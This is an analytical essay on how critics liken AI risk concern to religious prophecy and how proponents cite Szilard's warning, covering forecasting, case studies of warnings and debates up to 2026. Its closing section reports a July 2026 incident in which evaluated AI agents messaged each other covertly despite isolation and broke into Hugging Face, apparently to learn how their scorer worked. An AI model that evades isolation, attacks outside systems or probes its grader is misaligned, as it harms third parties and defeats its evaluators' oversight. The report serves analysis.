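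The writers may also have seen little to gain from replying, though none of them gave this as a reason. People who deny belonging to a cult draw attention to their own character, and they can hardly prove the denial. A critic replying to the Szilard story would have to admit that experts can be wrong, which nobody had disputed, and then explain what physicists knew about neutrons in 1933. This explanation fits Lanier less well than Cegłowski, because Lanier tried not to insult anyone. He said that people who hold a ridiculous mythology are often great people, and mentioned "a cool Pope" and cool rabbis.

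Lanier also criticized people who infer from accelerating progress in neuroscience that scientists will soon understand the brain. He called this inference absurd because nobody knows how far away the goal is or what obstacles lie on the way, and he named the habit "premature mystery reduction". He concluded, "We just have no idea." Russell's story about Szilard supports the same conclusion, since a physicist in September 1933 could not have known how far away atomic power was. Both men therefore had grounds to reject Brooks's estimate of centuries. They could then have debated what people should do when they don't know how long they have, which would have been a better question than whether believers resemble a sect.

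### Reference class tennis

If the two sides had answered each other, they might have played "reference class tennis", as people on Yudkowsky's forum had in 2010. A critic would cite the Millerites, a proponent would reply with Szilard, and they could go on to perpetual motion from the critic and the Wright brothers from the proponent, continuing until one of them ran out of historical examples.

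Trading historical comparisons has no natural end, because choosing a reference class requires the same judgement that the two sides were trying to avoid using. People who cannot agree whose reasoning to trust may hope to settle the question by looking at history. But whether AI belongs with religious prophecies or with nuclear physics depends on how AI works and on what its critics and proponents actually claim, so they carry their original disagreement into the choice of class. Graves answered the visitors in robes with one comparison of his own, the Wright brothers, then turned to the arguments themselves.

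The term "outside view" made matters worse. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* gives "reference class forecasting" as another name for it and cites a 1993 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. In June 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in "Taboo 'Outside View'" that people had stretched the term so far that it did more harm than good. His list of things he had heard people call the outside view included counting similar cases, extending a trend, deferring to a survey, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it is weird. One well-known model of when advanced AI might arrive appeared both on this list and on his list of things people called the inside view.

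Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" he met involved a reference class. He mainly objected that people trusted the other methods because of the good reputation of reference classes. Psychologists have evidence that people plan better when they check how long similar projects took, but that evidence does not show that people forecast better when they distrust whatever sounds like science fiction.

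Kokotajlo's list helps separate the arguments of 2014 to 2017, several of which could have been called outside views. The visitors in robes are an example of doubting a claim because it is weird. MIRI's remark that most millenarians had been wrong refers to a reference class, though MIRI did not count its members. Etzioni relied on deference to experts. The Szilard story is an analogy, which Kokotajlo describes as a reference class held to lower standards, with fewer cases and looser similarities.

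Yudkowsky's rule for identifying an analogy was much like the 2010 point about Christmas shopping. If a new case differs from the examples more than the examples differ from one another, the speaker is drawing an analogy, whatever they call it. The Millerites and Dorothy Martin's group both announced a date and a rescue for the faithful. Bostrom announced neither, so by this rule the religion comparison is also an analogy. Nobody can apply the rule to the Szilard story, because it is a single example and the rule needs at least two to compare.

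Not everyone accepted Kokotajlo's advice. One commenter had rarely found the term confusing, since people usually explained which method they meant, and only wanted them to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". The commenter also feared that people who gave up bad outside-view reasoning would replace it with worse inside-view reasoning, a concern close to Cegłowski's worry about clever people. Yudkowsky expected people to just relabel whatever they were doing as reference class forecasting. Kokotajlo thought even this would be progress, because others would then ask which class they meant and why it was the best one.

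### What a shared test would need

Both sides relied on frequencies that nobody had counted. To estimate them, a researcher would need a set of warnings collected before the outcomes were known, such as every warning that reached one government office in a given decade. Raters who did not know the outcomes would judge how apocalyptic each warning sounded, and others would record what experts said at the time. The researcher would check which warnings came true only after both steps were finished. The researcher would also need a rule, fixed in advance, for how to treat disasters that people had averted.

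The collection would have to be large. If 1% of warnings are true, 2,000 warnings contain about 20 true ones. If half of those 20 sounded apocalyptic, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish 50% from 90%, but it would not reveal a modest difference. The result would also apply only to disasters that leave someone to record them.

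### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

In 2017 the security experts Clarke and Eddy published *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, an attempt to explain how to recognise a true warning. In Greek myth, Cassandra foresaw the fall of Troy but could not persuade anyone. According to Big Think, a Cassandra in the book's sense is always an expert with strong data whom other experts dismiss, and Clarke and Eddy searched history for such people after noticing a pattern in disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and Fukushima. Their template covers the person giving the warning, the decision makers, the critics, and the predicted event, including whether it seems too ridiculous to believe.

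Clarke and Eddy tried to assess the believer and the denier together, which neither comparison had done, but their cases do not allow it. Shelf Awareness's review of *Warnings* (2017) describes seven case studies of past warnings, all of them accurate. In the invented example, this would mean studying a few of the 120 true warnings that experts had dismissed and leaving out the 18,810 false ones. The Szilard comparison has the same weakness, with one accurate warning instead of seven.

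Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) tests the book's advice on warnings that the reviewer, an investor, knew about. One of the book's heroes had correctly predicted the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008. The reviewer replied that thousands of equally competent people try to attract attention by warning about some company, and he ignores most of them because he can't tell which are right. When he applied the book's criteria to warnings about the swindler Bernard Madoff, they suggested a fairly low priority, and for several others, including warnings about Al Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s, he got only a "maybe".

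In scoring the Madoff case, he listed "Off-Putting Personality" among the features that supported the warning, so by the book's criteria an unpleasant messenger can be a point in favour. Cegłowski, in his example of the robes, treated a strange manner as a reason for distrust. Deciding between these views would require knowing how common such people are among those whose warnings prove wrong, and seven correct warnings do not provide that information.

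The book also covers warnings whose outcomes were still open in 2017, including Yudkowsky's about AI. The reviewer thought it described his concerns fairly well, but found a false claim in it that nearly every expert expected an intelligence explosion within seventy years, when fewer than half did. Clarke was confident in the book's current warnings, and wrote in his article *Cultivating Cassandras* that society was ignoring people "who are very likely to be right". Seven past successes chosen in hindsight do not justify that confidence.

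Still, this list of open cases is closer to a proper test than the historical chapters, because Clarke and Eddy named the warnings before anyone knew how they would turn out. One warning was about pandemics, and Covid-19 arrived within three years. This success was not very informative, because pandemics had happened before and many experts expected another. The reviewer had also pointed out that experts would probably call the precautions inadequate however good they were.

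Clarke also wanted the American government to set up a small group, with members from every cabinet agency, to recognise important warnings. If such a group recorded every warning it received, including those it rejected, it would eventually produce the data his book lacked.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review by the environmental-health researchers Hansen and Tickner, started instead with warnings that people had called false. In 2001 the European Environment Agency had published a volume of cases in which authorities ignored early warnings. Its editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none that they considered suitable. For the second volume, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that someone had described as over-regulation.

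Hansen and Tickner accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. The four cases that qualified were the American response to swine flu in 1976, warnings that the sweetener saccharin caused cancer, limits on irradiated food, and extra maize planting in 1971 to guard against a crop disease. Of the other 84, they classed 28 as real risks and 32 as undecided. In 11 no regulator had acted, in 7 the critics had defined the risk too narrowly, and in 6 the precaution created a risk of its own.

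Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that authorities wrongly ignored. Their count of four in 88 depends heavily on how they define a false alarm. The 11 unregulated cases include the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which large studies did not bear out. The claim frightened many British parents, but no authority restricted the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner do not count it as a false alarm. Their definition makes sense in a study of regulation, but someone who wants to know how often warnings are wrong would count it.

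Excluding the 13 cases of narrow definitions and new risks, 4 of the 32 settled cases (12.5%) were false alarms. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, the share would be 15 of 43 (35%), and if all the undecided cases were false too, it would be 47 of 75 (63%). These assumptions are extreme, but they show how much the share depends on the definition. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

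Even a perfect classification would not give a base rate for warnings. The 88 cases came largely from a few writers who argued that governments over-regulate, so they are a sample of complaints about warnings. Clarke and Eddy drew their historical cases from successes, while Hansen and Tickner drew theirs from alleged failures. Combining the two collections would not help, because the ratio of hits to misses would depend on how long each pair searched. Neither pair recorded how apocalyptic the warnings sounded, and most of the 88 concern chemicals, food and medicines rather than human extinction.

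One of the four confirmed false alarms shows the risk of trusting a reference class because of its record. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. As far as scientists then knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the programme ended, and it killed or harmed some of them. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and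 how many lives were at stake.

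## 2018 to 2026: both comparisons as AI advanced

After 2017, writers carried both comparisons from talks and blog posts into books for general readers. The two appeared close together in a comment thread in 2025 and in a magazine essay in 2026, but nobody compared them at length. The facts behind them changed more, as several of the most senior people in AI began to give the warning themselves and, by the summer of 2026, investigators had a real case of misbehaving AI agents to study.

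### Szilard in three books

Russell retells the Szilard story in the first chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019), writing that the problem of releasing nuclear energy went "from impossible to essentially solved" within a day. "Essentially solved" is too strong, since Szilard then spent five years failing to find an element that would sustain the reaction.

On Edge, Russell had disputed Brooks's estimate of centuries. Now he accused some colleagues of "denialism" for working on AI while denying that the field could ever reach its long-term goals. He compared them to a bus driver who drives as hard as he can toward a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of gas first. Russell himself thought success quite unlikely in the next few years and said it would take several breakthroughs.

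Russell also tried to explain the denial. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an extract from the book, he discusses a report in which AI experts doubted that superhuman AI was possible. He suspects "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against anything that looks like an attack. This is a debunking argument like the ones critics had made with religion, but aimed at the experts. Like those arguments, it can show at most that the experts' denial is weak evidence about AI, not that superhuman AI is possible. His other argument is better because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He asks what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

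Scott Alexander opened his January 2020 review of the book with Arthur C. Clarke's law that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. Alexander said he was only half joking. Anyone who took the law seriously could never treat eminent scientists' doubts as evidence that a technology was impossible, so no survey of experts could reassure them.

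Toby Ord made the comparison most carefully in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks to humanity's survival. He repeats the stories of Rutherford, Fermi and Wilbur Wright, but adds that scientists have also announced many technologies that arrived decades late or never. He concludes that an eminent scientist's dismissal of a technology is a reason to doubt it, but not reliable enough to bet our lives on. Unlike Clarke's law, this gives the expert's opinion some weight. When Ord turns to AI, in a passage that Nautilus published as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, he starts from the 2016 survey of researchers rather than from Szilard.

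In the same book, Ord called the case for AI risk more speculative than the case for any other major risk he covered. Asked about this later in the podcast episode *Toby Ord*, he said it was "certainly less speculative now". But in an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded on 2 July 2026, he thought an intelligence explosion unlikely and said AGI could easily be more than a decade away. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists 14 common mistakes discussed in that interview, including "Dismissing dissenting experts".

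Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone if built with anything like current methods. On the book's companion website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they use Szilard to explain why they give no date. They point out that Szilard understood the chain reaction better than almost anyone, yet could not have told Roosevelt in his 1939 letter that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. This use of the story fits the history well and doesn't depend on Rutherford having been foolish.

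The page has another anecdote about Wilbur Wright, in which he despairs that flight will take a thousand years. In Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, Wright had said fifty. Some recorded forecasts about AI are more useful. In 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049. In 2022 they expected it in 2037, and in 2023 in 2033. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July 2025.

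These misses are better evidence about AI forecasts than anything that happened in 1933, though Yudkowsky and Soares chose only misses in one direction. On Metaculus's own question list in July 2026, the forecast date for what seems to be the same event was October 2032, so it had hardly moved in three years.

### Pinker and Russell in June 2020

Steven Pinker had written about "techno-prophets" and Russell had told the Szilard story twice on the record. But in their long conversation on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), neither man mentions Szilard or Rutherford, or compares concern about AI risk to a religion.

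Pinker came nearest to the comparison with religion when he said that in many discussions one could replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "miracle" and the sentence would read the same. Russell answered that machines already play Go better than any human, and that researchers can list the ways Go differs from the real world: the whole board is visible, the rules are known, and a game lasts a few hundred moves. Researchers relax these conditions and look for methods that still work. Russell argued that a system that needed none of the conditions could make decisions in the real world at the same level.

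Their main disagreement was about goals. Pinker thought the frightening scenarios were self-refuting, because a machine that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would not be intelligent. Russell called the number of goals a red herring. He argued that however many goals designers specify, they amount to one ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will leave out things that people care about but never thought to mention. His example was the colour of the sky, which nobody lists among human values, though many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

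Both men then used nuclear power as a precedent. Russell said the industry's experts had promised that nothing could go wrong, and that after Chernobyl people lost the benefits of the technology because the industry had neglected the risks. Pinker replied that Chernobyl killed a fraction of the number who die every day from burning fossil fuels, and that the fear it caused had done far more harm by keeping countries from building reactors. This time the two sides were discussing the same case, and their conclusions could both be right, since engineers can be overconfident about a technology whose dangers the public exaggerates.

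Russell had warned against confident predictions of what a field could not do, but he also dismissed one path to superhuman AI. When people told him they would scale up deep learning by another three orders of magnitude and surpass human intelligence, he said, "I just smile." Researchers still dispute whether scaling alone could do that, but it produced far more than most of them expected.

### The religion comparison becomes political

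Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made the comparison part of a political critique in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, seven overlapping movements that hope in various ways for technology to bring a far better future. Gebru and Torres argue that the race to build AGI grew out of these movements, that the movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that people who expect AGI to bring paradise belong to the same tradition as people who expect it to cause extinction.

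They name people and organisations, which Lanier did not, and the overlap they describe is real, as MIRI's early ties to transhumanists show. But an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true, and the bundle does not easily explain why Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the work that others in it are racing to finish.

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, attacks technology billionaires for promising a kind of salvation through superintelligence, space colonies and escape from death. Like Cegłowski, he combines this charge with inside-view arguments, for example about how hostile Mars is to human life. An essay for the Social Science Research Council relies on Geraci and argues that stories about AI follow the pattern of Judeo-Christian prophecy, in which upheaval comes before a new Eden. That pattern fits Kurzweil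 but not *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence would lead to human extinction.

The press applied the comparison to Yudkowsky personally. *The New York Times* called him "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher", in a passage reposted on a blog by Currier. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a hostile review of the 2025 book, says that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired an activist known as Ziz, whose "rationalist cult" is accused of leading to several murders and suicides. Neither Lanier nor Cegłowski had pointed to a group like this. If the accusations are true, the culture around AI risk concern produced at least one dangerous sect. They are much weaker evidence about the thousands of other people who read the same stories, and no evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

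Other writers continued to cite failed prophecies. In June 2024 the philosopher Neil Levy wrote that predictions of doom "have always failed to materialise" (*Dreaming of the End of the World*). He also repeated Festinger's account, a year before Thomas Kelly published his criticism of it. Proponents answered the argument from past failures without citing Szilard. The forum post *Memetic Judo #1* concedes that the argument is technically valid but calls it weak, and the blog Cold Button Issues mentions the reply that today's arguments for a coming catastrophe are much more sophisticated than the older ones.

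A secular precedent was more damaging for proponents. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* in 1968, when the world had three and a half billion people. The population has since passed eight billion, and the mass famines Ehrlich predicted did not come. Ehrlich was a scientist who described a mechanism for disaster and did not promise heaven, so he resembles the people who warn about AI much more than William Miller does. He is also a good counterexample to Szilard, because he was a scientist who gave an early warning and was wrong. But Pessimists Archive chose him because he failed, just as Russell chose Szilard because he succeeded.

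### A comment thread and a magazine essay

In 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson read a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a blog post of the same title, he recalled that around 2008 he and most of his colleagues had considered Yudkowsky's worries "comically premature". He now called the abilities of systems such as ChatGPT the greatest scientific surprise of his lifetime. He still doubted parts of the argument, including the step where an AI invents nanotechnology that covers the Earth within days, but he thought governments should become more cautious.

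Both kinds of comparison appear in the comments, though nobody connected them. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo quoted Scott Alexander as writing, "People have accused me of being an AI apocalypse cultist." Alexander mostly rejected the accusation but admitted that it fit his experience. After years of debating how AI would behave, he felt like a Christian who had spent his life interpreting Revelation and then watched the beast rise from the sea, with slightly longer horns than he had expected. A few comments later, a reader expressed distrust of Yudkowsky because of his views on the origin of Covid. Aaronson replied that picking at Yudkowsky's mistakes was like picking at what Churchill got wrong about German rearmament in the 1930s. Churchill, like Szilard, serves here as an example of a man whose warning people should have heeded.

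Another reader asked what the ten-year head start on AI safety had achieved. Aaronson agreed that this was a fair question about the early years. He added that Yudkowsky, by persuading rich and powerful people that AGI might come soon, played a part in the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI and may have hastened what he feared. Aaronson called this one of the great ironies of our lifetimes. He did not mention Szilard, but this is the closest parallel to Szilard's life that anyone drew in these exchanges, since Szilard feared a German bomb and helped to create an American one.

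Palladium's essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) presents fear of AI as the latest in a series of technological apocalypses that never happened. It finds only a partial match between these prophecies and millenarian movements. Both affect believers in similar ways, but millenarians expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, while the modern prophecies end in ruin.

Palladium also dates the popular fear that technology would destroy civilization to the period after the First World War. It finds almost no such fear during the Industrial Revolution, and in the later nineteenth century only the "coal question", a worry among intellectuals that industry would end when the coal ran out. Palladium takes this timing as a clue that something in modern Western culture creates a demand for such predictions. But people may simply have begun to fear new weapons when weapons became much more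 destructive, and Palladium agrees that they were right to expect worse ones. In 1932, the year before Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, British politicians were debating how bombers might wipe out civilization.

The Palladium essay presents Szilard as a source of false alarm. In 1950 he popularised the idea of the cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread fallout that would stay lethal for years, and many people came to fear that a war would leave the whole Earth uninhabitable. The essay objects that weather spreads fallout too unevenly to cover the globe. Nobody built such a bomb, so his warning was never tested, but this physical objection seems reasonable. If it is right, the man who gave the proponents their best example of a true warning also gave the critics one of their examples of a false one. He was famous when he gave the false warning, but not when he gave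 the true one.

Palladium does not draw this conclusion, or mention that people cite Szilard in defence of AI risk concern. Its list of failed predictions also has a familiar defect, because it includes industrial pollution, which by its own account became manageable because most wealthy countries made companies clean up. Palladium says at the start that readers should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction separately, so it does not claim that the list settles the question about AI.

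### After the authorities changed their minds

The Szilard comparison depends on an eminent person dismissing the technology, and by September 2026 such people were harder to find. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize for their work on deep learning, were warning the public. Brundage had cited Bengio as one of the early doubters. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

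People outside the field also recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book, including Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and Jon Wolfsthal, who had advised an American president on national security. The actor Mark Ruffalo called the book a fire alarm, although Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that there would never be a fire alarm for AGI.

Some prominent experts still disagreed. Yann LeCun, who shared that prize with Hinton and Bengio, said that large language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, disputed that OpenAI's newest model was AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). These claims are narrower than Rutherford's headline. LeCun is judging one method, as Rutherford did in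 the full *Times* report and physicists did in 1939 when they rejected a bomb made of natural uranium. He could be right about that method, and someone else could still find another that works.

Critics of AI risk concern have a good reply to all these prominent supporters. Religions also gain rich and powerful converts, whose support can spread a creed but doesn't make it true. In the earlier invented example, experts took 40% of true warnings seriously and 5% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 8. If money and fashion raised these figures to 60% and 40%, the ratio would fall to 1.5, and the experts' support would hardly be evidence that a warning was true.

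The reply applies best to the heads of the laboratories. Lanier's parallel with a priesthood fitted Bostrom badly in 2014, because the people who profited from AI were not the ones who feared it. By 2026 some people both profited from AI and feared it. One of Aaronson's readers suspected that AI's promoters talked about doomsday to distract the public from the harm they were already doing. A call to slow down could cost a leading company sales, but it could also hold back its competitors, so outsiders cannot easily tell why the company makes it. Hinton and Bengio have less to gain, so their change of mind is better evidence than a company's call to slow down.

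### The Hugging Face incident

In June 2026 Cegłowski's talk was circulating again. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended it and quoted his remark that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers", interesting but "completely inaccessible to experiment". The article did not mention MIRI's reply, or that Cegłowski had limited his remark to the technology of 2016.

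An attack the next month tested the remark. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, published its own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

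In 2016 people could only argue about whether a machine with a harmless goal would take harmful steps towards it. In 2026 investigators could read what the agents had written to each other, so Cegłowski's remark no longer holds for this part of the argument. The incident also weakens Pinker's 2020 reassurance that engineers would test a system thoroughly before giving it control over anything, because the agents did the damage during a test.

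The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. According to a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, their thesis depends on three questions they have not settled: how hard it is to align an AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. The agents' conduct is relevant to the first question, since their makers did not want them to attack anyone, and to the third, because people had a warning and investigated it. It does not show whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Breaking into one company falls far short of controlling the world's resources, and METR did not conclude that the agents were trying to escape human control or harm people.

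Researchers can test parts of the prediction, though nobody could test the whole of it and publish the result. Physicists tested part of Cegłowski's own example, the burning atmosphere, when they measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

The blog Internet of Bugs complained in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* that no experiment or evidence could affect the doomers' predictions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a similar charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They had an interest in the matter, since critics had told them that the work of their company, Mechanize, would destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares make the charge harder to answer by refusing to give a date. This protects them from the embarrassment Miller suffered when his date passed in 1844, but it also means that a year without disaster cannot count heavily against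 them. Szilard had no date either, but he could name an experiment to test whether uranium released neutrons, and a negative result would have ended his hopes for uranium.

How much the July incident should change anyone's view depends on how likely each side would have thought such an attack beforehand. Suppose people who fear extinction would have put the chance of one by 2026 at 90%. If sceptics would have said 60%, because badly specified software often misbehaves, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. If they would have said 10%, the ratio is 9. Few people on either side had published such a figure before July.
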